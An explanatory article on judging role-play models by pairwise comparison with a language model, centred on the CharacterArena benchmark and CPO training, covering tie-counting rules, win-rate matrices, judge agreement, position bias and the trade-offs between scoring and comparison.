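# Pairwise win rates judged by a language model: CharacterArena, position bias and what head-to-head comparison can show

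## Comparing two outputs with a model as judge

Pairwise comparison with a language model as judge is a way to evaluate other language models on tasks that have no single correct output. An evaluator gives two models the same task, shows both results to a third model and asks which is better. Researchers use the method for general chat, writing and role-play, in which a model plays a character in an improvised conversation with a user.

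*CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a role-play evaluation called CharacterArena. In one scene, Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, is lounging against a peach tree and eating a peach on the eve of a heavenly banquet. He flicks the pit into the jade flask the user is holding, denies that he is stealing, and asks why the user bears a mark that he carved five hundred years ago. Two models continue the scene as Sun Wukong in separate conversations, with another model playing the user. One might build a mystery around the mark, while the other picks a fight. The judge, the model DeepSeek-R1, then receives both transcripts. Its instructions are to take a real user's point of view and decide which character that user would rather keep talking to. It lists the strengths and weaknesses of each conversation, compares them, and outputs "A", "B" or "Tie".

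### Why role-play has no answer key

A grader can check a sum or run a program, but has no such way to check whether the Monkey King should explain the mark at once or tease the user about it for ten turns. *MEMROLE* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which trains role-playing models on novels, says that open-ended role-play "admits no verifiable answer". It adds that even a character's decision is hard to grade, since the same choice may follow from the character's past or merely coincide with it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls measures of overlap with a reference answer ineffective for open-ended questions.

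Some parts of role-play have correct answers. Li and colleagues also run LifeChoice, a multiple-choice test in which a model picks what a character from a novel decided at a turning point. But a model can do well on this test and still do poorly in conversation. LLaMA-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, gets 79.9% of the choices right, slightly more than the 79.1% of MemRole-32B, the larger of the two models they trained. In open conversation, an LLM judge gives LLaMA-3.1-70B 44 points out of 100 and MemRole-32B 64.

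Ye and colleagues settle on three qualities that people want from a role-play partner. Consistency means staying in character even when the user is provocative. Coherence applies to each sentence, the conversation and the fictional world, so modern technology should not appear in a medieval fantasy. Creativity, which they call the central goal, means moving the plot forward, engaging the user and telling the story well. Creativity and consistency can conflict, because a model that invents new material about a character risks contradicting what the user already knows. *PingPong* (Gusev, 2024), another role-play benchmark, uses similar criteria: character consistency, entertainment value and fluency.

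Those lists come from researchers, but there is also some evidence from users. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,468 character descriptions from Character.AI and 2,078 Reddit posts about the platform. It found two main uses: intimate role-play that resembles romantic fiction, and stories that user and chatbot create together within a particular scenario or setting. These uses fit the emphasis that Ye and colleagues put on plot and immersion. Some users complained that chatbots escalated sex and violence inappropriately, while many found that there was too little. An instruction to judge like "a real user" therefore doesn't specify which of these users the judge should imitate.

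### The judge and what it outputs

An LLM judge is a language model used to assess other models' outputs. In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, it grades one output at a time on a scale. PingPong uses pointwise scoring. Two judge models grade every turn of a conversation from 1 to 5 on each of Gusev's criteria, and the benchmark averages their grades.

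Zheng and colleagues popularized both pairwise and pointwise judging. Several groups, theirs included, had already tried GPT-4 as a grader by 2023, but nobody had studied the practice systematically. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including role-play, and Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two models. For pairwise judging, they instruct the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a brief explanation, and then output one letter for the first answer, the second or a tie. For pointwise judging, they list the same factors and ask for a rating from 1 to 10. In the role-play category, GPT-4 won 67.9% of its comparisons on average, GPT-3.5 won 60.6%, and the much weaker LLaMA-13B won 15.1%.

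When they split a two-turn exchange across two prompts, the judge had trouble locating what each assistant had said earlier. Putting both complete conversations into one prompt greatly reduced the problem. CharacterArena also gives the judge both complete conversations in one prompt, though its transcripts are much longer.

### Ties and the win rate

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons with a given opponent that it wins. That sounds unambiguous until a tie comes up.

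A comparison can end in a tie because the judge calls the two outputs equally good or because its verdict changes when they swap places. To guard against the second problem, a cautious evaluator runs each comparison in both orders and awards a win only if both runs pick the same output. This rule can produce far more ties than the judge declares. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), the judge compared continuations of web text and answered "about equally good" in 0.3% of calls, yet 22.8% of matches ended in a tie. Nearly all of those ties came from inconsistent verdicts rather than from judgments that the texts were equally good.

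Now suppose that model A meets model B in 50 scenes, the number that Ye and colleagues use for each pair, and that A has 27 wins, 8 ties and 15 losses. A's win rate depends on what happens to the 8 ties:

| Treatment of ties | A's win rate | B's win rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 27/42 = 64% | 15/42 = 36% | 100% |
| Half a win for each | 31/50 = 62% | 19/50 = 38% | 100% |
| A loss for both | 27/50 = 54% | 15/50 = 30% | 84% |

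All three rules for counting ties are in use. Zheng and colleagues compute win rates both with and without ties. *CoArena* (2026), a paper on rating computer-using agents, describes half a win for each side as the standard approximation. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by their benchmark scores and has no LLM judge, counts a tie as a win for neither side, so in effect both lose.

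Dropping ties is the riskiest of these methods when ties are common. A model that wins 2 scenes, ties 48 and loses none gets a win rate of 100%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 52%, which better reflects how close the two models are. If ties count as losses, 50% no longer means that the models are level. A model with 22 wins, 10 ties and 18 losses is ahead of its opponent but has a win rate of 44%.

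The last column of the table offers a partial check when a paper does not state its tie rule. If the win rates of A over B and B over A add up to 100%, ties were either absent, dropped or split. The same check works on averages. Li and colleagues had 20 people compare six models, and the six win rates average exactly 50.0%, as expected if every model was compared with every other and ties did not count against both sides. They state no tie rule for their comparison by an LLM judge, and they give win rates in one direction only. In that comparison, MemRole-32B wins 49.0% against GPT-5. This puts it slightly behind if ties count as half a win, but if they count as losses, a tie rate of just over 2% would put it ahead.

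### Who plays whom

A win rate also needs an opponent, and evaluations differ in how they supply one.

CharacterArena compares every model with every other and records the results in a win-rate matrix, where the cell at row *i* and column *j* holds model *i*'s win rate against model *j*. Later role-play papers use the same format. In the matrix in *AdaMARP* (2026), for example, the paper's own model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wins 94% of comparisons with the original Qwen model and 84%, 99% and 100% against three rival role-play versions of it. A full matrix shows how each model does against each opponent, but the number of pairs grows quickly. *K* models make *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 models make 10 pairs and 20 models make 190. At 50 scenes per pair, 20 models need 9,500 verdicts, or twice that if the evaluator runs both orders, as *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent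 Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) does in its own all-against-all comparison of AI agents. Evaluators often average a model's row into a single figure, which depends on which opponents are included, since a model that all the others beat easily will tend to raise their averages.

Comparing every model with one fixed baseline reduces the number of comparisons, so 20 models need only 20 sets. Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of general prompts, works this way. In the version that *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes, the judge first writes its own solution, then compares each model's answers with those of Gemini-2.5-Pro in both orders. RPBench-Auto uses a fixed baseline for role-play.

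So does the MemRole paper, which appeared in November 2026 and shows that the method is still current. Its headline results are pointwise scores, but Li and colleagues add a pairwise check in which DeepSeek-V3.2 compares each model with GPT-4o and with GPT-5, in random order. The results illustrate the weakness of the design:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4o | Win rate against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
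| MemRole-32B | 56.5% | 49.0% |
| HER-RL | 46.5% | 38.5% |
| MemRole-8B | 46.0% | 41.0% |

HER-RL, an earlier role-playing model, ranks ahead of MemRole-8B when the baseline is GPT-4o and behind it when the baseline is GPT-5. The gaps are small, and if the check used the benchmark's 200 conversations, half a percentage point is a single conversation, so the reversal may well be noise. Still, the judge never compared the two models directly in this check, and a reader who saw results for only one baseline would have ranked them without knowing that the other baseline reversed the order. Human readers gave MemRole-32B a win rate of 72.3%, but against a weaker field that included neither GPT model. The paper therefore reports three win rates for MemRole-32B, which are hard to interpret without knowing the opponent in each case.

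The remaining design replaces the LLM judge with human users. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where visitors type any prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They learn which models they were comparing only after voting. The site asks for votes rather than scores because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Visitors who cannot choose can vote "tie" or "both are bad", but a rating formula may not preserve that distinction. CoArena, for example, records a similar "both unacceptable" option separately but treats it as a tie when calculating ratings. In ratings of this kind, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains, a draw moves the two models' ratings towards each other, so the higher-rated model loses points.

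LLM judges are used because human votes are slow and expensive to collect, but the judges are themselves evaluated against human votes. Raw agreement is a poor measure by itself, because two judges who pick at random among A, B and tie will agree a third of the time, or half the time if ties are excluded. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could take. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

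Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. When Li and colleagues checked their automatic scores against human experts on 300 responses, the two agreed in 89.4% of cases, but kappa was 0.77. People also don't agree very well with each other on role-play. Three graduate students who compared conversations for Ye and colleagues reached 0.473 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, even after the team had excluded every case in which all three gave different verdicts.

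## How CharacterArena turns conversations into win rates

Many role-play benchmarks, including CharacterEval and CharacterBench, give a model an unfinished conversation and score its next reply. Because the model did not write its character's earlier lines, it has to continue a story it might never have told, and a single reply is little evidence of whether it can sustain a plot. In CharacterArena, which Ye and colleagues introduced in August 2025 and use alongside those two benchmarks, two models each build their own conversation over many turns, and the judge compares the complete conversations.

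### From a profile to two conversations

Each comparison starts with a character. Ye and colleagues collected 294 profiles of real people, custom-made characters, and fictional characters from novels, comics, films, television and games. Sun Wukong's profile covers his birth from a stone, his magical powers, his loyalty to the monk he once escorted, his love of fighting and peaches, and his hatred of restraint and deceit. DeepSeek-R1, which also serves as the judge, wrote a scenario to suit each character. For Sun Wukong, it wrote the peach-tree scene on the eve of the banquet.

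For each pair of models, the evaluators run 50 simulations, drawing a character and scenario for each simulation. Both models play that character opposite the same user simulator, a language model that plays the human user. The evaluators tell both models to make the conversation as interesting as possible, move the plot forward, speak in the character's voice and avoid dwelling on the character's past. Each reply must fit on a single line, with actions and thoughts in parentheses.

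The published prompt for the two models contains the character's name and profile but not the scene description, which only the simulator and the judge receive. Sun Wukong's opening line mentions fruit and the mark but not the banquet, so a model playing him has no information about the banquet unless the user brings it up. The judge can still mark the model down for contradicting the scene.

The simulator is instructed to be "a relatively passive user" who only responds, adds no new content and writes one sentence at a time. This leaves the storytelling to the model under test, so an inventive user can't make up for a dull character. But a model that is good at developing a user's ideas gets little chance to show it, and the simulator poorly represents the Character.AI users who create stories together with the chatbot.

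The conversation runs for 15 turns. Ye and colleagues print one in which a small Qwen model, trained with their method, plays Sun Wukong. The opening line centres on a mark that the user denies having. Sun Wukong tells them to look more closely, then changes the subject, and the mark never comes up again. He boasts that he caused a heavenly calamity five hundred years ago and swings his staff at the user, who collapses and begs for mercy. He spares them, offers them a token to call on him with, vanishes, reappears and trips over. At the end, the user asks to come along to the banquet, and he puts them off until another time.

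The simulator in this conversation is less passive than its instructions require. It adds that the user is guarding the peach orchard and will lose their life if anything goes wrong, and much of the later conflict comes from this. If the simulator gives one model an idea like that but not the other, the verdict partly reflects luck. Repeating the exercise 50 times evens out some of that luck, but only if the simulator helps both models equally on average.

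### What the judge looks for

DeepSeek-R1 receives the profile, the scene and the two conversations, which are shown in random order so that neither model always benefits from its position. It runs at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next word, so repeated runs should give nearly the same verdict.

The judge's main question is whether a real user would want to keep talking, so it should focus on how attractive and immersive each conversation is. It should also consider coherence and fidelity to the character, though Ye and colleagues call fidelity an "auxiliary measure". A judge that follows these instructions could reasonably prefer a lively Sun Wukong who sometimes slips out of character to a faithful but dull one.

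The prompt then lists criteria under six headings:

| Heading | What the judge should look for |
|---|---|
| Plot development | Stalling, rushing past important events, clichés |
| Information density | Vagueness, slogans or preaching in place of events |
| Immersion | Sensory detail, small gestures, a sense of time and place, reactions such as a faster heartbeat or a knowing smile |
| Storyline | Foreshadowing, reversals, suspense, misunderstandings and other surprises |
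| Interactivity | Misreading the user, repetition, questions or hints that draw the user in |
| Coherence | Garbled text, contradictions, forgotten events, abrupt changes of topic, behaviour that doesn't fit the character |

Fidelity to the character comes last among the criteria, as a subheading of coherence. The criteria have no weights, and the judge may consider other things. The original Chinese prompt also includes two examples of good storytelling, which the paper's English translation omits. In one, a detective pushes an evidence bag at the user and demands to know why the user's fingerprints are on the murder weapon. In the other, an elf pricks up its ears and asks whether the user heard something in the bushes. Both are cliffhangers, so they probably strengthen the judge's preference for suspense.

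The judge must write its analysis before giving a verdict. Its comments must be specific and, where possible, cite numbered sentences from the transcripts.

Ye and colleagues don't publish a verdict on the Sun Wukong conversation, but the criteria suggest what a judge might write. The attack and the reprieve should count as strengths under plot development and storyline. The abandoned mark is a fault, because good foreshadowing has to connect to later events. Another fault is the line in which Sun Wukong notices that the user isn't very afraid, just after the user has fallen to the ground trembling. The prompt doesn't specify how many such faults a good fight scene can outweigh, so that depends on the judge's preferences.

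The 50 verdicts for a pair of models become two cells in the win-rate matrix, one for each model's wins over the other. Ye and colleagues do not state how they count ties. Opposite cells always add up to 100%, so a tie can't count as a loss for both models. Ties also seem to have been rare. With 50 conversations and no ties, every win rate would be an even percentage, because each conversation is worth two percentage points. Of the 51 different pairings in the published matrices, 43 have even percentages. If ties were common, odd percentages should appear about as often. Whether ties were dropped or split therefore probably made little difference.

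### The training method behind the test

Ye and colleagues built CharacterArena alongside a training method, Comparative Policy Optimization (CPO), and used it to test whether CPO improves models' role-play. They first trained three open models, two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of LLaMA-3, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate examples. They used 13,230 role-play dialogues and roughly 50,000 pieces of story writing as examples.

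Reinforcement learning came next. At a given point in a conversation, the model writes 16 alternative replies. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acts as the reward model and scores them, and training makes the better replies more likely. The established method that CPO competes with, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the reward model score each reply separately. It then converts each score into an "advantage", which determines how strongly training favours or discourages that reply:

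advantage = (score of the reply − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences when the scores are close together. In an example from Ye and colleagues, three replies score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50. Their advantages are −0.7, 1.41 and −0.7, so training strongly favours the second reply because of a 0.01 difference that could easily be noise.

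Under CPO, the reward model instead analyses all the replies together, ranks them and scores them relative to one another, perhaps as 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The formula for the advantage stays the same, so these scores would give advantages of about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. Because small differences in score still produce large advantages, CPO helps only if the ranking is more accurate than separate scores would be. Ye and colleagues found that group scores matched human ratings more closely. They also subtract a penalty for length, which starts above 68 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reduces the reward to zero for any reply above 128.

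Two simpler training methods served as further opponents. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains the model on the best reply in each group, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer the best reply to the worst. Ye and colleagues tried both with separate scores and with group scores. CPO had these win rates in CharacterArena:

| CPO's opponent | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | LLaMA-3-8B |
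|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 75% | 54% | 66% |
| GRPO | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| RFT, separate scores | 74% | – | 66% |
| RFT, group scores | 64% | – | 64% |
| DPO, separate scores | 88% | – | 72% |
| DPO, group scores | 67% | – | 66% |

CPO wins every comparison, though a 54% win rate is a split of 27 to 23 and could easily be due to chance. The results for Qwen2.5-14B are odd because CPO beats GRPO 68% of the time and GRPO beats SFT 66% of the time, yet CPO barely beats SFT.

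The matrices also include direct comparisons of group and separate scoring within the simpler methods. DPO with group scores beats DPO with separate scores 78% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 80% on LLaMA-3-8B. For RFT, the figures are 56% and 46%. The RFT results are too mixed to support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that group scoring consistently improves every method. Still, group scoring wins six out of seven contests if the three between CPO and GRPO also count as tests of it.

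A separate matrix compares four commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wins every comparison with MiniMax-abab5.5s and with Doubao-Pro-Character, ByteDance's role-play model, and 96% of those with GPT-4o. Doubao beats GPT-4o 84% of the time and MiniMax 88% of the time, and GPT-4o beats MiniMax 72% of the time. None of these models was compared with a CPO model, so the results don't show how CPO compares with them. CharacterEval ranks Doubao first, with 3.51 points to Claude's 3.41, whereas Claude beats Doubao every time in CharacterArena. This may be because Claude is much better at sustaining a long conversation, which CharacterEval doesn't test, or because DeepSeek-R1 rates Claude's style higher than CharacterEval's scoring model does.

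### Training on the test characters

The character profiles Ye and colleagues used for reinforcement learning are the same as those in CharacterArena. A CPO model could be rewarded for playing Sun Wukong in training and then play him again in the test. It may have learned to role-play better in general, or only to play the characters it was trained on better.

The reward prompt also resembles the judge prompt. Both prompts reward foreshadowing, reversals, suspense and misunderstandings, as well as description that appeals to the five senses. Both list a faster heartbeat, held breath and a knowing smile as physical reactions in the user. Only the reward prompt covers emotional development and includes a severe penalty for long replies, and it applies to single replies rather than whole conversations. The reward model and the judge are different models, so CPO does not train directly on the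 judge's verdicts, but it does train towards many of the criteria that the judge later applies.

This affects comparisons with the SFT models most. Those models had no rewarded practice with the test characters and no training on the checklist, so CPO's and GRPO's wins over them could reflect either advantage. Comparisons between CPO and GRPO are fairer, because both trained on the same characters with the same reward model. CPO's win rates over GRPO of 58%, 68% and 68% are therefore the best evidence in the matrices that judging replies together improves training. They show that CPO is better at producing what the checklist rewards, at least with characters used in training. They are weaker evidence that users would enjoy the result more, because the checklist is only one view of what makes good role-play.

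CharacterEval and CharacterBench offer a partial check, since they have their own characters and scoring models. Ye and colleagues say that CharacterArena's results align closely with both. For Qwen2.5-7B this is fair, but the other two models improve much less on the outside benchmarks:

| Change from SFT to CPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterEval | 3.29 to 3.36 | 3.38 to 3.38 | 3.20 to 3.20 |
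| CharacterBench | 3.33 to 3.49 | 3.57 to 3.59 | 3.29 to 3.36 |
| CPO's win rate over SFT in CharacterArena | 75% | 54% | 66% |

LLaMA-3-8B wins two thirds of its comparisons after CPO but gains nothing on CharacterEval. GRPO slightly lowers Qwen2.5-14B's scores on both outside benchmarks, yet the GRPO version beats the SFT version in 66% of CharacterArena comparisons. These results could mean that practice with the test characters and checklist inflated the win rates, or that reinforcement learning mainly improved long conversations, which the outside benchmarks can't measure. Running CharacterArena with characters that none of the models had trained on would help separate these explanations.

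### When two CharacterArena results are comparable

Other researchers can reuse the protocol with their own models and scenes, as *AdaMARP* (January 2026) does for role-play with several characters and changing scenes. One model plays every character except the user. Another, the scene manager, decides who speaks next, when the scene changes and when a new character enters. The comparisons use 100 scenarios, five for each of 20 topics. The scenarios come from synthetic data that the researchers held back from training, so they overlap less with the training data than those in the original study. They still share their topics and method of construction with the training data, which may favour the paper's own model over its rivals.

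*AdaMARP* lists six criteria for the judge, which match the headings of the original prompt, and refers readers to the original paper for the exact wording. Several other parts of the test differ:

| | Ye and colleagues | *AdaMARP* |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes per pair of models | 50, drawn from 294 characters | 100 |
| Participants | One character and a user | Several characters, a user and a scene manager |
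| Simulated user | Passive | Has a profile and a motive |
| Length | 15 turns | 20 turns |
| Test material | Same characters as in training | Scenarios held back from training |
| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 | Not named for these comparisons |

"Turn" has two meanings here. In the Sun Wukong conversation, 15 turns means 15 user messages and 15 replies, plus the opening line, or 31 messages in all. In *AdaMARP*, a turn is a single message from either side, so 20 turns make a shorter conversation than 15 turns in the original.

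The models in *AdaMARP* also write in different formats. The paper's own model learned to combine speech with thoughts, actions and descriptions of the surroundings. Two competing models leave out either thoughts or surroundings, and a third writes only speech. The researchers excluded all three from their human evaluation because readers could have recognized them by their format, but kept them in the CharacterArena comparisons. The judge could presumably detect the same differences, and its immersion criteria reward descriptions of the surroundings. Some of the wins may therefore come from format rather than better storytelling.

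Two CharacterArena win rates are comparable only if they were measured with the same opponent, pool of scenes, instructions to the models, simulator, conversation length, judge model and judge prompt. A fresh sample of scenes from the same pool adds only noise, but a new pool changes what the test measures. A simulated user with plans of its own also changes what the test measures, because a model then has to follow as well as lead. The published English translation of the judge prompt omits the detective and the elf, so a team that copied it would give the judge less encouragement to reward suspense.

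The tie rule has to match too. *EvolvingWorld* (2026), another role-play framework, counts ties as wins when it compares its judge with human readers. That rule would give the model in the earlier example, with 27 wins, 8 ties and 15 losses, a win rate of 70%, higher than any of the other three rules would. Ties were rare in the *EvolvingWorld* comparison, so the rule had little effect on the result.

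Comparing win rates can be misleading when the opponents differ. CPO on Qwen2.5-7B beats its starting point 75% of the time, while the model in *AdaMARP*, built on the same Qwen model, beats its own starting point 94% of the time. The higher win rate doesn't establish that the second training method works better, because CPO's opponent had already learned from thousands of role-play dialogues, while the opponent in *AdaMARP* was the general-purpose Qwen model with no extra role-play training. Finding out which method works better would require running the two trained models against each other in the same scenes, with characters that neither had seen in training.

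## Why compare instead of score

CharacterArena compares conversations in pairs, although scoring each one out of ten and averaging each model's scores would take far fewer calls to the judge. Ye and colleagues chose comparison because they think separate scores are unstable, people judge partly by comparing, and two conversations that start from the same scene make a fairer contest. Many others share part of this view. *Who can we trust?* (2026), for example, describes pairwise judgments as generally more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgments. Experiments support this for some judges and tasks, but other experiments have found the opposite.

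### Separate scores are noisy and bunch together

Ye and colleagues point out that a judge might score the same reply 0.8 one time and 0.7 or 0.9 another. This variation does little harm when one reply deserves 0.9 and the other 0.4, but it matters when both deserve about 0.8. Judges often score most outputs within a narrow range.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems in *ArenaRL* while training models to plan trips and write research reports. In one example, they had a judge repeatedly score a group of answers to the same query. Scores for the same answer varied about as much as scores for different answers. They argue that the problem gets worse as training succeeds, because the answers become more alike while the noise remains.

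Averaging can reduce the noise in a judge's scores, but repeating the same prompt achieves little when the judge runs at temperature 0. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. An evaluator normally sees only the most probable score. Suppose the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 for reply A, and 60% on a 7 and 40% on a 6 for reply B. Both replies would normally get a 7, but their weighted averages are 7.4 and 6.6.

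Wang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, a collection of reply pairs labelled with the better reply. Using the average score instead of the most probable one raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. The most probable scores had tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. In about 70% of those ties, the better reply had the higher average, so the models had a real preference in many pairs that the most probable scores showed as equal.

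With averaged scores, GPT-4o still fell slightly short of the 90.5% it reached when it compared replies directly. Llama did better with scores than with both replies in one prompt, where its best result was 76.8%. Wang and colleagues believe that comparing two texts at once takes a stronger judge. They also found that averaging helps less when the judge explains itself first, because by then it has usually settled on one score. CharacterArena's judge, DeepSeek-R1, reasons before every verdict, so averaging would probably help it little.

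More test items improve reliability only up to a limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated this limit for a single judge telling systems apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The limit was between 0.600 and 0.798 for separate scores, depending on the set-up, and 0.986 for comparisons in both orders, which reached 0.93 with 24 items. Comparison also introduced a new and sizeable source of variation. Reliability only means that the judge would rank the systems the same way again, so a judge that always preferred the longer conversation would be very reliable.

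Bunching may also matter less for rankings than it seems to. If every score falls between 6 and 7 but better work always scores higher, the order is still right. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found something similar when it checked LLM reviews against human scores. The advantage of comparison came from where the scores fell on the scale, not from a better ordering of the papers, and that advantage disappeared after recalibration.

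### A comparison needs no fixed standard

To give a conversation 7 out of 10, a judge needs some idea of what a 7 looks like. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) describes direct scoring as a comparison with a hypothetical baseline at different levels of the scale. There is no agreed standard for a 7 in a role-play conversation with the Monkey King, and a judge may shift its own standard from one conversation to the next. In a pairwise comparison, the judge compares each conversation with the other instead.

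Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, avoided scores for a similar reason when they collected human preferences on role-play. They had annotators rank five replies to the same message because they expected explicit scores for subjective qualities to add noise.

An evaluator can try to supply the missing standard with a rubric that describes what earns each score. But Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges respond to the rubric's layout as well as its content. They rearranged the rubric's five descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position preference would then choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time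 and the last 16.8%. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, changing the order of the criteria shifted the average score on one criterion by up to 0.8 points out of 5.

Pointwise scoring has order effects too, and they can change which output comes top. For prompts with four candidate outputs, Xu and colleagues compared scores from the usual rubric order with averages over ten balanced orders. The top output changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of this was probably ordinary noise, because GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position bias and its top output still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

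Averaging over a few different orders reduces position bias and takes little extra computation. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with humans that ten orders gave, while repeating a single order ten times gave only 8%. Giving the judge worked reference points for both ends of the scale reduced the position preference by about a third, which suggests that the preference comes partly from the lack of a clear standard.

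### Superficial differences stand out side by side

A drawback of judging an output against its rival is that this draws attention to any difference between the two, important or not. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, compare the judge to an interviewer who hires the more fluent speaker over the stronger engineer. They tested scoring and comparison on two sets of reply pairs with human verdicts. MT-Bench contains ordinary replies, while each pair in LLMBar-Adversarial has one reply that follows the instruction and another that looks better but doesn't follow it.

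| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Adversarial pairs, scores | Adversarial pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

On ordinary pairs, every judge agreed with humans more often when it compared the replies than when it scored them, but the reverse was true on adversarial pairs. GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when it compared adversarial replies. Comparing instead of scoring lowered GPT-3.5's agreement on these pairs by 16 points and GPT-4o's by only 2, so the drop seems to shrink as judges improve. Comparison's lead on ordinary pairs may be partly an artefact of whole-number scores, which often tie. When Jeong and colleagues averaged over the score probabilities on another set of ordinary pairs, comparison's lead with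 GPT-4o as the judge was under 4 points.

Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that had led judges to wrong verdicts, and 64 accurately described what was wrong with the reply the judge went on to choose. They therefore proposed PREPAIR, a hybrid method in which the judge analyses each reply in a separate prompt and then uses both analyses to compare them. With PREPAIR, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on adversarial pairs rose from 68% to 78%, which matched its accuracy when it scored replies.

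CharacterArena's prompt also tells the judge to analyse each conversation individually before comparing them, but the judge can see both while it does so. A similar prompt tested by Jeong and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by less than a point. GPT-4o did equally well with that prompt and with a version that showed it only one output at a time during the analysis. A weaker judge apparently has to read each output without seeing the other, while a stronger one may not.

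Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a larger effect. They recorded which of two replies each judge preferred, then rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its content. The rewrite overturned the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two replies, but in 9% when it scored each reply separately. Size made little difference across the four open judges, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

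They also gave the judges pairs of replies that both followed every formatting instruction and asked only which followed the instructions better, so the correct verdict was a tie. Separate scores tied on 85% to 93% of pairs, while direct comparisons produced ties on only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed them. Other prompts discourage ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, tells the judge to choose a winner unless the replies are "truly indistinguishable".

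If a judge picks randomly between equally good outputs, the harm is limited because the win rate will approach 50% over many scenarios. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found roughly this pattern. GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of replies differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10, yet it still picked winners, and often changed its pick when asked again. A consistent preference for a superficial feature is worse. If the judge favours assertive replies and one model always sounds more assertive, adding scenarios will only make that model's undeserved lead look more certain.

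These results don't apply neatly to role-play, where manner is much of what the judge should assess. An assertive tone is irrelevant to whether a reply contains three paragraphs, but it matters in a portrayal of Sun Wukong, who shouldn't sound timid. Scoring's resistance to rewording could therefore be a weakness here, since a scale too coarse to register a change of tone may also miss a better performance.

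### The same scene, but different conversations

Both models play the same scene in a CharacterArena comparison, so neither can win because it got an easier scene. Scoring can also have this advantage if the scenes are matched. An evaluator could run every model through the same 50 scenes, score each conversation and compare the models scene by scene.

The two conversations also diverge from the models' first replies. Suppose one model's Sun Wukong asks who gave the user the jade flask, and the other's knocks it out of the user's hands. The simulator then has to answer a question in one conversation and react to an attack in the other. By the last turn, the two simulated users may have different jobs, motives and secrets.

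The test should count some of this divergence, because a model whose question draws an interesting answer from the user deserves credit for what follows. Running many scenes averages out luck, but not a simulator's tendency to respond better to some styles than to others. For example, a passive simulated user can cower convincingly when a model attacks, but may give a flat answer when a model invites it to invent a story.

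Ding and colleagues avoid divergence by testing pairs of conversations that are identical except for the character's final message. The earlier conversation can't favour either side, but like CharacterEval and CharacterBench, this design only tests a single reply to a history the model didn't write. CharacterArena could keep its full conversations and generate several per model from each scene, which would at least show how often the verdict depends on the path a conversation takes.

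### The group-scoring experiment

Ye and colleagues tested whether a judge does better when it sees alternatives together. They selected 50 points in role-play dialogues and had a model write five candidate replies at each, 250 in all. Human raters and three LLM judges scored the replies. Each LLM judge scored them both separately and in groups, with all five replies to the same message shown together, much as the reward model does in CPO.

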